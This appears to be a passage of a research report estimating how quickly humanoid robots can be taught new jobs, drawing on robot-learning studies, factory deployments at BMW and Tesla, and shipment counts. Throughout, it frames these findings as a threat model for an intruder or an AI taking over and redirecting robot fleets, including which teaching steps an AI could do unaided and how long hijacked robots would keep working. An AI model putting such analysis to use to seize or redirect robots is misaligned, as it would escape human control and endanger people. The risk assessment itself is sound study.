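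Suppose the gripper usually closes a centimetre to the left of a pot's handle. In the few attempts that worked, it happened to close further right. The critic learns to give those movements a higher value, and the nudges gradually shift the grip to the right.

The robot starts with a success rate of 2 to 5 percent, so nearly all its attempts fail at first. MIDAS therefore stores successful attempts separately and uses them more often when training the critic. Performance fell when the researchers removed this step.

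| Test | Success after one demonstration | Success after practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Long, average of ten simulated tasks | 33.5% | 91.2% |
| Weakest LIBERO-Long task (two tins in a basket) | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| RoboCasa, average of three simulated kitchen tasks | 22.2% | 89.3% |
| RoboCasa, loading and closing a dishwasher | 0% | 0% |
| Real robot, knife and doughnut on a plate | 27% | 80% |
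| Real robot, two blocks in the correct containers | 40% | 67% |

The RoboCasa average leaves out the dishwasher task, on which the robot never succeeded. Including it would lower the final average to 67 percent. The failure also shows that one demonstration isn't always enough to get practice started.

The real robot had two arms and practised the plate task for five to six hours. Kowshik and colleagues measured each success rate over 15 attempts, so the robot went from 4 successes to 12 on the plate task and from 6 to 10 with the blocks. The first improvement is unlikely to be luck, but the second could be.

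Practice added movements that the robot wouldn't otherwise have tried. When the researchers had π0.5 simply imitate its own successful attempts, its average on LIBERO-Long rose only to 39 percent. A method that steers the model among movements it already tends to make brought no improvement. At one difficult moment the researchers examined, the movement that worked was far outside the range of what the one-demonstration policy produced. A separate method with a similar design, DICE-RL, reached 89.3 percent on the same tasks, so the result doesn't depend on the details of MIDAS.

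Pretraining was still essential. Practice failed when an image network trained from scratch replaced π0.5's internal summary. A general image model that had not been trained on robot data worked, but it needed much more practice.

What the robots learned was narrow. Changing colours, textures or the wording of the instruction had little effect on success, because the frozen π0.5 could already handle such changes. But when the researchers swapped the starting positions of two objects, success on the five tasks tested fell from 88.7 percent to zero. When they replaced an object with one of a different shape, average success on four tasks fell from 92.5 to 29 percent. Success on a bowl task stayed at about 91 percent because the same grip worked on the new bowl. The policy failed when the replacement was a different kind of object altogether.

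Kowshik and colleagues fixed part of this without more demonstrations. They gradually widened the range of starting positions during practice, and the robot then handled large shifts in position nearly as well as a policy trained on 50 demonstrations. Cases that required a new grip or strategy stayed hard. An intruder who taught a robot with the two objects in one arrangement might therefore find that it fails in a building where they are the other way round.

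### Practice with a person at hand

Robots can learn much faster from practice when people step in. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at Physical Intelligence for tasks that need millimetre precision, such as driving a tiny screw or plugging in a network cable. π0.6 could pick up the screwdriver but often failed to line it up with the screw.

They first recorded one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task and fine-tuned π0.6 on them. They then froze it and trained it no further. A small add-on network compresses π0.6's internal activity into a short summary, the "RL token", from which an even smaller policy learns to adjust the proposed movements. Because this policy is so small, the robot can update it hundreds of times a second. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

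−Q(x, a) + β ‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the summary together with the robot's own position, ã is the chunk that π0.6 proposes, and a is the adjusted chunk. Q is again a critic's estimate of success. The second term penalizes differences between a and ã, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The robot therefore keeps to the original movement unless the critic predicts a gain that outweighs the penalty.

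Xu, Springenberg and colleagues ran 400 to 1,000 practice attempts per task, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot data. A person decided when to hand control to the small policy, corrected it when it got stuck, and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20 to 65 percent.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that collecting 15 minutes of robot data for the network cable took two hours, including resets and other overhead. The typical insertion fell from 228 time steps (about 4.6 seconds) to 66 (about 1.3 seconds). People steering the same robot typically took 2.9 seconds. The robot had learned to press the plug against the socket and wiggle it, which nobody had demonstrated.

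Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, report the most reliable results. The Stanford team fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg, threading a flower into a bottle and potting a pool ball. The model then succeeded in an average of 20.5 of 30 attempts, or 68 percent. After an average of 19 minutes of practice, it succeeded in all 30 attempts at every task. With 30 attempts, the true success rate for any one task could be as low as about 89 percent.

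A person with a controller took over when the robot went wrong, often at first and eventually not at all. Training the robot only to imitate these corrections raised its average to just 22.1 out of 30 and made it worse at the pool shot. The robot also needed its pretraining. With the standard amount of practice, a method that starts from scratch made the pool shot once in 30 attempts and never picked up the cube in another task.

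The 19-minute figure understates how long it takes to teach a robot a new job, because it leaves out the demonstrations, the time people spent resetting objects, and the work of positioning cameras and writing a program to detect success. If the overhead was similar to that of the network cable, collecting 19 minutes of data would take about two and a half hours. The six hours in the Carnegie Mellon study are not directly comparable, since that robot started from one demonstration and a much lower success rate.

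### When the robot has the wrong hand

Training can't help if the robot is physically unable to do the job. In the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence gave up on turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve. The robot couldn't peel an orange with its gripper either, but it succeeded with a metal tool.

A tool like this is cheap, but every robot needs one. Somebody has to deliver it and either fit it or leave it where the robot can pick it up. A new hand costs more and may require new training, because old demonstrations show a different hand closing around the object. At BMW, the hands changed between the two jobs because Figure replaced the whole robot.

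### Which parts of the teaching an AI could do

Every method so far relied on people, but an AI could plausibly take over some of their work. Coaching is the easiest part to hand over, since it consists of looking at camera images and writing short instructions. The fine-tuned high-level policy already does this for jobs that a person has coached, and planners such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 work in a similar way.

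An AI that can write code could also judge the attempts. Dong and colleagues wrote a short program for each task to detect success. The program for scooping sweets picks out the sweets by colour, checks that the scoop has risen above a certain height, and then checks whether the number of sweets near the target container has changed. These programs were right more than 95 percent of the time.

Demonstrations are harder for an AI to supply, but MIDAS needs only one. An AI might obtain it by controlling the robot through simple commands, as Gemini 4 Argon does, and saving the first attempt that works. CaP-X, which also relies on a language model, succeeded about 16 percent of the time when the instruction named a different object. That rate is too low for a useful worker, but if each attempt had an independent 16 percent chance, the AI would have about a 97 percent chance of at least one success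 in 20 tries. The robot could then practise, starting from that demonstration.

None of these experiments combined the steps. The calculation is optimistic because a program that fails once may fail the same way every time. The AI would also have to recognise which attempt had succeeded.

Resetting the scene is a harder problem. After the robot pots the ball, something has to put the ball back on the table. Dong and colleagues list human resets as a limitation of their system. An AI could avoid them by practising in simulation, using a second robot, or choosing jobs that the robot can undo by itself, such as moving a box. It couldn't easily practise breaking things, and a robot rehearsing an odd job hundreds of times in somebody's warehouse would attract attention.

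### From one robot to thousands

The table lists the methods roughly in order of the resources they need, from fewest to most. The success rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | New data | Time | Success | Human help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New instruction, π0.7 (Ai and colleagues) | none | seconds, or longer to find good wording | 60–80% on new short tasks | somebody words the request |
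| Coaching, π0.7 (Ai and colleagues) | spoken steps | up to 5 minutes per run, several runs | better than a single instruction, no figure | a coach, until the high-level policy takes over |
| One demonstration, real robot (Kowshik and colleagues) | one recording | one run of the task, plus training | 27–40% | one demonstration |
| Many demonstrations, Robot Olympics (Physical Intelligence) | under 9 hours for most tasks | longer with resets | 52% | an operator throughout |
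| One demonstration and practice, real robot (Kowshik and colleagues) | one recording and practice | about 6 hours | 67–80% | one demonstration |
| Demonstrations and corrected practice, EXPO-FT (Dong and colleagues) | demonstrations and 14–35 minutes of practice | longer with resets | 30 of 30 on each task | demonstrations, corrections and resets |
| Demonstrations and corrected practice, screw insertion (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues) | 1–10 hours of demonstrations, 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice | longer with resets | 20% before practice, 65% after | demonstrations, corrections and a verdict on each attempt |
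| New tool or hand | possibly new demonstrations | a visit to each robot | depends on the job | somebody on site |

All but the last of these methods produce a prompt or a set of weights, which the owner can copy to every robot of the same model. If teaching takes L hours in total and each robot needs s hours of separate work, retasking n robots takes:

total hours = L + n × s

If teaching a new task takes 20 hours, that is just over a minute per robot in a fleet of 1,000. If every robot also needs a half-hour visit to fit a new tool, the visits would take 500 hours, or 25 times as long as the teaching. For a large fleet, reducing the teaching time further therefore matters much less than whether the robots can do the new job with the hands they have and the objects already around them.

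Conventional robots share some of this advantage. An engineer who has programmed one arm can copy the program to others of the same model, as long as their grippers, clamps and parts are in the same places. But a new job often changes those things, which adds to s in every cell. A humanoid that can find a different object with its cameras and pick it up with the same hand may have an s close to zero.

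That is least likely when the robots work in different places. A thousand identical robots in a thousand buildings will encounter different shelves, doors and boxes, and the MIDAS policies failed completely when two objects swapped places. Whoever retasks such a fleet must either teach the job in enough arrangements to cover most of the buildings or adapt the policy in each one. Varied teaching raises L, but it still has to be done only once. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes suggests that varied teaching can work at least about half the time for common chores, given far more data than any experiment in the table used.

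## What humanoid robots have done in factories, warehouses and homes

Laboratories often test a robot on a task only a few dozen times, with engineers in the room. That is too few attempts to reveal uncommon faults. If a robot drops a part once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 30 attempts has about a 3 percent chance of catching it, but a robot that does the job 240 times a shift will drop a part about every four shifts. Deployments also reveal things that short tests rarely measure, such as joint wear, battery life and how often a person has to step in. They can also show whether owners ever move a robot from one job to another.

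Companies choose which deployment figures to publish, and a robot maker has much more reason to announce how many parts its robots have moved than how many they dropped. Even in the best-documented case, at BMW, the robot's maker published its targets and totals but, as Assembly Magazine pointed out, no data on how well the robots met the targets. Some of the missing data can be estimated from the totals.

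### Loading sheet metal at BMW

BMW first tried Figure's robots at its Spartanburg plant for several weeks in 2024. Afterwards, BMW Group said that no robots remained there and that it had no definite timetable for bringing any back, though it would keep working with Figure to collect data and train them. Figure 02 returned in 2025 to do production work.

The job, normally done by people, was to take three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place them on a welding fixture, to within 5 millimetres, in about two seconds. Conventional six-axis arms then welded the parts.

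Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours, and loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* reports the same totals from BMW. Neither company has said how many robots shared the work.

Figure describes this as an 11-month deployment, and BMW as ten months. But 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, so Figure 02 was running for a little over half of that time. Preparation probably took much of the rest. Figure began testing at the plant within six months of first getting Figure 02 to work, and had it on the active line every working day within ten months. It needed those months for a single job, with BMW's full cooperation, though it was also developing a new robot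 at the time.

Figure set three targets for the job:

- The whole cycle had to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
- The robot had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles in each shift.
- Nobody should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift.

The totals allow a rough check on the first target. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, so the average was:

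1,250 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30,000 cycles = 150 seconds per cycle

That is nearly twice the target, but the robot may not have been slow. If cars reached the station only every 150 seconds, a robot that finished in 84 would have waited the rest of the time, and Figure may have counted the wait as runtime. At that average, the robot handled about 240 sets of parts in a shift, compared with about 430 if it had worked continuously at the target speed.

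At 240 cycles a shift, a robot that barely met the accuracy target would misload about two sets a day. To also meet the third target, it would have to notice and correct those mistakes without help. Figure says it learned from "every intervention logged", so there were some interventions, but it doesn't say how many.

Figure is more open about the hardware. It reports "minimal" failures and says the forearm failed most often. The forearm has to move in three directions in a small space without overheating, and in Figure 02 it also had a circuit board that relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. In Figure 03, the company removed that board and its moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer, a repair an owner could not have made with a software update.

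### Sorting parts into trolleys

BMW announced the second job, in which Figure 03 sorts loose parts from containers into a trolley, on 25 June 2026. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly workers. This is the closest thing to a retasking that any humanoid deployment has produced so far, since the same two companies put the same line of robots to different work in the same plant. Much more than the job changed, though:

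| | First job, 2025 | Second job, from June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | Figure 02 | Figure 03 |
| Hands and wrists | original hands, circuit board and moving cables in the forearm | touch sensors, cameras in the palms, new wrist electronics |
| Software | hand-eye coordination algorithms and calibration tools | Helix 02, a vision-language-action model |
| Place | body shop | Hall 52, for assembly and logistics |
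| Work | put three known parts on a fixture | sort loose parts and pull a heavy trolley |

The software was an important part of the change. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that a fixed series of movements can't do this sorting reliably, because the parts may have shifted, turned or slipped behind one another on the way to the plant. Helix 02 controls the hands, arms, torso and feet together, so the robot can step sideways while it reaches into a container and then lean back to pull the trolley. Nobody has reported how well Figure 02 would have done this job with Helix 02.

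Neither company has said how much data Figure collected for the second job or how many people worked on it. The first job ended in 2025, and BMW announced the second nearly six months later or more. That gap doesn't show how long retasking takes, because Figure was also replacing its whole fleet with a new model during that time. A better test would be for Figure to send one of the new robots back to the body shop for a week, with the same hands and different model weights, and publish how long it took to get the robot working. If it took a day, Figure 03 would be far easier to redirect than a welding arm, but much of that difference would disappear if it took three months.

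The second job was also at an earlier stage than the first. Figure calls it a "first demonstration" and gives no hours, part counts or success rate. A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that the company was focusing on validating the application and gaining experience, and had no target number of robots to announce (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*). In August 2026, BMW's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

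BMW has a detailed 3D simulation of Hall 52, including how workers move, which could make the robots' next change of job quicker. BMW uses it to plan work for people, and linking it to the training of Figure's robots is outside the project's current scope. If BMW made that link, Figure could rehearse a new job in the simulation before a real robot attempted it. An intruder who stole the simulation could do the same without BMW's staff seeing.

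### Optimus inside Tesla

Tesla has built far more humanoids than BMW has tried. Lambert, relaying a September 2026 report in The Information, writes that Tesla uses most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection rather than factory work. Those that work in its factories are programmed for specific tasks and stay in tightly controlled, supervised areas. Tesla intends to sell a different version, which will have to meet stricter standards for durability and reliability.

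*Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports that Tesla is struggling to make the robot's hands last and to assemble them reliably. The company is developing a "sensing glove" that carries the touch sensors, so that a worn set can be swapped quickly without replacing the hand. This is a sensible way to keep a robot running in a factory that has spare gloves and someone to fit them, but a robot controlled by an intruder would not have that support.

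Tangermann also reports that the robots can take days to learn a basic task, even though Tesla has hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. That is slow for a single robot compared with reprogramming an arm that already has the right gripper. The training time would matter less across a fleet, since every robot could use the result. But the skill would have to work outside the supervised area where Tesla taught it, which is reportedly difficult for Optimus.

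Lambert and Tangermann both summarise The Information, so their articles count as one piece of evidence, but Tesla has since confirmed the main points. On an earnings call in October 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the AI, the electromechanical design and the reliability all needed more work, and that Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use. Lambert reports that an Optimus engineer on the call named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware, along with custom gears whose reliability was still a concern. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but withstand constant wear, and that they can't heal like skin.

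Some of these problems were already known in 2025. That year, Electrek's *Tesla Optimus is in shambles as head of program exits, production delayed* reported that the robot had yet to prove useful in Tesla's factories, and DIGITIMES listed overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and inadequate batteries among the robot's faults. More than a year later, Tesla was still worried about gears. But 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that most of the electromechanical design has begun to settle, with the hand as the main exception.

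To address the AI problem, Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks. The company collected driving data from customers' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of humanoids. According to 易, Tesla is also using robots that watch factory workers, teams that record demonstrations, and internet videos of people. The Academy would add data from the robots' own attempts, including failures, and from reinforcement learning in simulation. If this works, Tesla will have a fleet that can practise almost any task its managers choose, and anyone who took control of the Academy would gain both the robots and a means of teaching them new jobs.

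Musk also promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, and complained that many humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that wouldn't hold up in the real world. *特斯拉股东会实录* (史, 2026) reports that he told Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026 that demonstration robots are relatively easy to make, but that it is hard to get a robot to work reliably for a long time in a real environment without engineers looking after it. Musk has usually been too optimistic about Optimus, so his admission is fairly good evidence of the difficulty. An intruder would probably have to manage without engineers too, since those who look after a fleet would be among the first people to notice that it was doing the wrong job.

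### Warehouses, other factories and homes

Of these robots, Agility's Digit has been in commercial use the longest. It began paid work at GXO's warehouse in Georgia in mid-2024, and in November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins there. That is roughly 280 bins a day for all the robots at the site combined, assuming five-day weeks over about 17 months. Agility plans other jobs for its robots, but Digit was still doing the same job in 2026, so its two-year record at the warehouse covers only one task.

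Boston Dynamics has a more athletic robot, Atlas, but has reported much less work on production lines. Its owner, Hyundai, said in January 2026 that Atlas would start putting parts in order at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030. If the schedule holds, Atlas will take about two years to move from its first job to a harder one, though much of that time may be spent proving that the robot is safe around people.

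UBTech, a Chinese company that makes the Walker S humanoid, has sold robots to many more factories. It recorded sales of 1,079 robots in its full-size humanoid category in 2025, for about 820 million yuan (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). That is about 760,000 yuan each, or a little over $100,000, including services. Teams of Walker S robots have carried, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. This is the widest range of factory work in any of these cases, but an individual robot may have done only one of these four tasks. Not every robot sold has gone to a production line, because some of the orders came from "embodied intelligence" data centres, where companies use robots to collect training data.

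Unlike most of its competitors, UBTech has also published an estimate of how its robots compare with people. It told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality.

In nearly all of this factory and warehouse work, the robots pick things up in one place and put them down in another. Figure 03 sorts car parts, Atlas is due to do the same, and Mercedes is testing humanoids from Apptronik for sorting and handling components. An intruder could find uses for the same movements, but success at these jobs is little evidence that the robots could handle power tools, cables or doors.

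Factories may not need humanoids. Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. If Armstrong is right, many factories will use specialised machines for these jobs and have fewer humanoids that could be redirected.

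Household tasks vary more than factory and warehouse work, and robots in homes have relied more on people. 1X began taking orders for its household robot, NEO, in October 2025. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it that month, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. For chores that NEO couldn't do by itself, 1X planned to let owners book a session with one of its operators, a stranger who would control the robot remotely and see into the home through its cameras.

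### Batteries, speed, breakdowns and help

The table compares the cases on the four things that matter most for a robot's useful output. The gaps are as informative as the entries, particularly in the column for human help.

| Robot | Battery | Speed | Human help | Hands and wear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure 02, BMW | worked ten-hour shifts, hours per charge not given | about 150 seconds per cycle on average, target 84 | some interventions, no count | forearm failed most often |
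| Figure 03, BMW | 4–5 hours | slower than people | no figure | new hands, no failure data |
| Optimus, Tesla | called inadequate in 2025 | no figure | works under supervision | fragile hands, doubts about gears |
| Digit, Agility | 90 minutes for Digit 5 | no figure for one robot | no figure | interchangeable tools |
| Walker S2, UBTech | no figure | 30–50% of a person's output at some jobs | no figure | no figure |
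| NEO, 1X (October 2025 trial) | no figure | about 5 minutes for three dishes | a person steered throughout | no figure |

Owners can work around short battery life by buying more robots. At Spartanburg, according to Automotive Logistics, one Figure 03 works for four to five hours and another takes over while it charges. If charging takes about as long as working, each robot can work for up to 12 hours a day, the number used in the earlier estimate of retaskable capacity. An intruder who kept the robots near their chargers could get the same hours from them. One who sent them elsewhere would have between an hour and a half and five hours before the batteries ran out, depending on the model and how fully charged the robots were.

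The speeds also fit that estimate, which assumed that robots work at half a person's pace. UBTech's range is a little lower, and it covers only jobs the company considers suitable for its robots. They would probably be slower at an unfamiliar job.

Human help is a bigger problem for an intruder than for an owner. When a robot at BMW gets stuck, somebody can reset it in a minute or so and it carries on for hours. Nobody will reset a hijacked robot, so its first serious fault may also be its last. If such faults occur at random, the share of a fleet still working after a time t is:

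share still working = e^(−r × t)

Here t is time in shifts, r is the average number of faults per shift that a robot can't clear by itself, and e is about 2.718. Suppose each robot needs help once per ten-hour shift on average, which a factory might find acceptable. After one shift without help, 37 percent of the robots would still be working, and after five shifts less than 1 percent would be. If they needed help only once in ten shifts, 61 percent would still be working after five. A company's count of parts moved might barely differ between the two cases, but the difference in fault rate would determine whether a hijacked fleet could do a week's work. In an attack lasting 20 minutes, about 97 percent of the robots would work to the end even with one fault per shift.

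Worn hands have a similar effect over a longer period. A robot whose fingers fail after a few hundred hours can still carry out a short attack, but keeping a power station running with such robots would require a supply of spare hands and something dexterous enough to fit them. Optimus's fragile hands are therefore a much stronger objection to scenarios in which an AI does without people than to sabotage scenarios.

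### Job changes in the field

None of these deployments shows one robot doing several unrelated jobs by itself. When BMW changed the job, it also changed the robot. Digit has kept to one task at GXO, Tesla has programmed its working robots for specific tasks, and the jobs UBTech lists are done by teams of robots. Figure's test in 30 homes came closer, with one model of robot doing three household chores, but each chore had its own policy and the robots were there only for the test.

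The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the owners may never have asked for a change. A factory divides its work into small jobs and repeats each one all day, so once a robot has learned to load sheet metal, its manager has no reason to give it something else to do. Welding arms also often stay on one job for years, although a skilled engineer could set them up for another.

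Makers advertise flexibility as the main reason to buy a humanoid. A company whose robot could load sheet metal in the morning and sort parts in the afternoon would surely want to show customers, because that would be a far better advertisement than another total of parts moved. Companies publish selectively, but that should make them more likely to publish a result like this. No company had done so by late 2026, which suggests that changing a robot's job at industrial speed and reliability is still difficult, or at least takes so long that nobody wants to publish how long.

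NEO did several jobs in one trial, fetching a drink and loading a dishwasher with the same body and hands. The skill came from the employee who controlled the robot through a headset. An intruder with access to the same controls could also make it do various jobs, but would need a person for each robot.

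## How many robots have been shipped, and how well forecasts have done

How much robot capacity could be redirected depends on how many robots exist and what each can do. Nobody keeps a register of humanoids, so market researchers and industry bodies estimate shipments. Their totals for the first half of 2026 range from about 19,000 to more than 40,000. Tesla's targets for Optimus were far too high, while at least one bank's forecast for China was too low.

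### Five counts of the same six months

Smart Analytics Global (SAG), a market research firm, put worldwide shipments at about 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). Zhang Feng, who heads a national humanoid robotics group, gave the highest total, telling a Beijing conference in August that China had shipped more than 40,000, according to 廖.

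| Who counted | Robots, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAG | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 | over 97% of robots made, over 85% of robots bought |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 | 86% for the five largest makers, all Chinese |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | no figure | 77.9% |
| Industry alliance | over 30,000 | no figure | no figure | Chinese makers only |
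| National industry group | over 40,000 from China | no figure | no figure | 97% |

SAG's and Counterpoint's shipment counts differ by about 2,900 robots. Most of the gap comes from two well-known companies, AgiBot (1,300) and Unitree (1,100). Differences in whether the firms count wheeled models probably don't explain it. Counterpoint Research notes that both firms rank the same five makers in the same order, with Galbot third, and Galbot's range includes a wheeled robot for heavy industrial work.

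Unitree's production figures allow a rough check. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) gives its total output as of 12 August 2026, excluding wheeled models. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, according to its prospectus. It is unlikely to have built many more than 3,000 before that, since IDC's figures imply that worldwide shipments were about 3,000 in 2024. That leaves at least 9,000 or so for the first seven and a half months of 2026. At an even pace, Unitree would have built about 7,500 of those by the end of June, which is closer to Counterpoint's figure than to SAG's. But production was speeding up, which would make the June total lower, and some of the robots may not have been shipped yet.

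IDC's total is harder to explain. IDC counts about 1,100 fewer AgiBot robots than Counterpoint does, but about 4,000 more from other makers. A broader definition of "humanoid" could have this effect. But IDC also reports 432 percent growth, which implies only about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025, fewer than SAG's 5,100. A broader definition should have given IDC a higher number in both years, unless the extra kinds of robot were mostly new in 2026.

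Counts also vary depending on whether they cover robots built, shipped or sold. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 of them and booked sales of 5,215. 廖 adds that some customers had not yet accepted their robots by the end of the year. The highest of these figures is about 10 percent above the lowest. Gasgoo's figure for Unitree in 2025 is 6,500, about a quarter higher than the lowest.

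Differences of this size can't explain the industry group's figure of 40,000. If Chinese companies made 95 percent of IDC's 25,000 robots, and the group counted production while IDC counted sales, the group's total would be only about 26,000. The group must have included many more machines, or counted something else, such as orders. It has not disclosed its method, and neither did an earlier report that put Chinese shipments at about 14,400 for 2025. An industry group also has a reason to prefer a large number. The three research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is therefore a better guide.

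Even that range may be less reliable than the firms' agreement suggests, because the firms probably get much of their data from the robot makers. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot gives its shipments as 9,700 and cites Counterpoint for its market share. Either Counterpoint got the number from AgiBot, or AgiBot chose the most flattering of three estimates. Either way, AgiBot's statement doesn't independently confirm the count.

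### Makers and buyers in China

China's share of the market is 97 percent in some reports and 78 percent in others. The 97 percent is the share of robots made by Chinese companies. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites SAG figures that put that share at more than 97 percent and the share bought by Chinese customers at more than 85 percent.

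IDC's 78 percent almost certainly refers to buyers rather than makers. In April 2026, IDC (2026) put Chinese makers' share of the previous year's shipments at 95 percent, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the same share for IDC's first-half data. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* reports that the five largest makers, all Chinese, have 86 percent in Counterpoint's data. Gasgoo gives AgiBot over 45 percent of the Chinese market, but this figure may be miscalculated. It roughly equals AgiBot's worldwide shipments divided by the number of robots in China, and AgiBot also supplies robots to the British supermarket chain ASDA.

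If Chinese customers buy almost only Chinese robots, the difference between the two shares is a rough estimate of exports. That gives about 4,300 robots in six months using IDC's figures (about 17 percent of its total), or 2,300 using SAG's (about 12 percent). Other countries' worries about Chinese suppliers therefore apply to only a few thousand new humanoids every six months so far.

American makers have a very small share of the market. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, according to the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026). So the best-documented factory deployments, at BMW and Tesla, use robots quite unlike the typical humanoid sold.

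### What people buy humanoids for

The typical buyer wants a performer, a research platform or a source of training data. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's shares for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Share of shipments |
| --- | --- |
| Entertainment and performance, research, education and data collection | over 60% |
| Guiding visitors and helping shoppers | about 19% |
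| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |

Rental companies in China hire out AgiBot's Lingxi X2, a half-size humanoid, for shows. Unitree's G1 leads in research and education. Leju, the fifth-largest maker, has robots in many of China's data-collection centres. UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics factories.

According to Counterpoint's figures, about 18 percent of the robots, or roughly 4,000, went to factories and warehouses. Some do more than carry boxes. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot's wheeled G2 inspects tablets at a factory in Nanchang, where its tests include audio and stray radio emissions. But the 18 percent includes robots on trial, so the share doing regular industrial work is smaller.

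SAG seems to contradict this, reporting that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. But SAG probably defines "commercial" broadly. Manufacturing, logistics, guiding and retail add up to only 37 percent in Counterpoint's data, so SAG's category can reach 70 percent only if it also includes many paid performances and rentals. Treating the whole 70 percent as factory work would overstate factory work's share about fourfold.

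Robots that perform for visitors still earn money. More than 300 AgiBot robots have worked at a theme park in Hengqin since September, and AgiBot's robots at ASDA work as shopping guides for over ten hours a day. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the third quarter's growth to parks, shops and other public places. An intruder who took over these robots would control a fleet already among crowds, which could help with spying or hurting people, but the robots have done little work handling objects.

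Prices also suggest that many of the robots are small. SAG expects nearly 60,000 shipments in 2026 and revenue of about $1.6 billion, or roughly $27,000 per robot. UBTech's revenue per full-size humanoid is more than $100,000, including services. A half-size robot can use fewer of the tools and shelves that people use, and better software can't increase its reach.

### The existing stock

Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Adding its figure of about 16,000 for 2025 and IDC's implied 3,000 for 2024 gives roughly 57,000 delivered worldwide by the end of September, though fewer are still working. Omdia estimates 13,000 for 2025 (Gizmochina, 2026) and IDC estimates 18,000 (CGTN, 2026), so the total could be off by a few thousand from that year alone.

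IFR's *World Robotics 2025* counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, or more than 80 for every humanoid shipped to date. Factories installed 542,000 of them that year. If each humanoid could physically do half of some new job, then, all else equal, each industrial robot would need to be able to do about 0.6 percent of it for the two groups to match in combined work.

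The earlier illustration of retaskable capacity used 16,000 humanoids and gave about 430 worker-equivalents. With 57,000 humanoids and the same assumptions, it gives about 1,500. That is probably too high, because it assumes that the average humanoid can physically do half of the new job, and many of these humanoids are half-size robots used for entertainment.

### Tesla's targets

According to Longport, Tesla originally planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, but Elon Musk reportedly gave up the 2025 target, mainly because of the robot's hands. Tesla had nearly 5 percent of the market in 2025, or fewer than 800 robots, according to Counterpoint data in Robotics and Automation News (2026). Omdia's estimate is lower.

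Tesla also cannot meet its 2026 target. Lambert, citing The Information, reports that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even if Tesla had reached 1,000 a week at the start of September, it would have made only about 17,000 in the last four months of the year.

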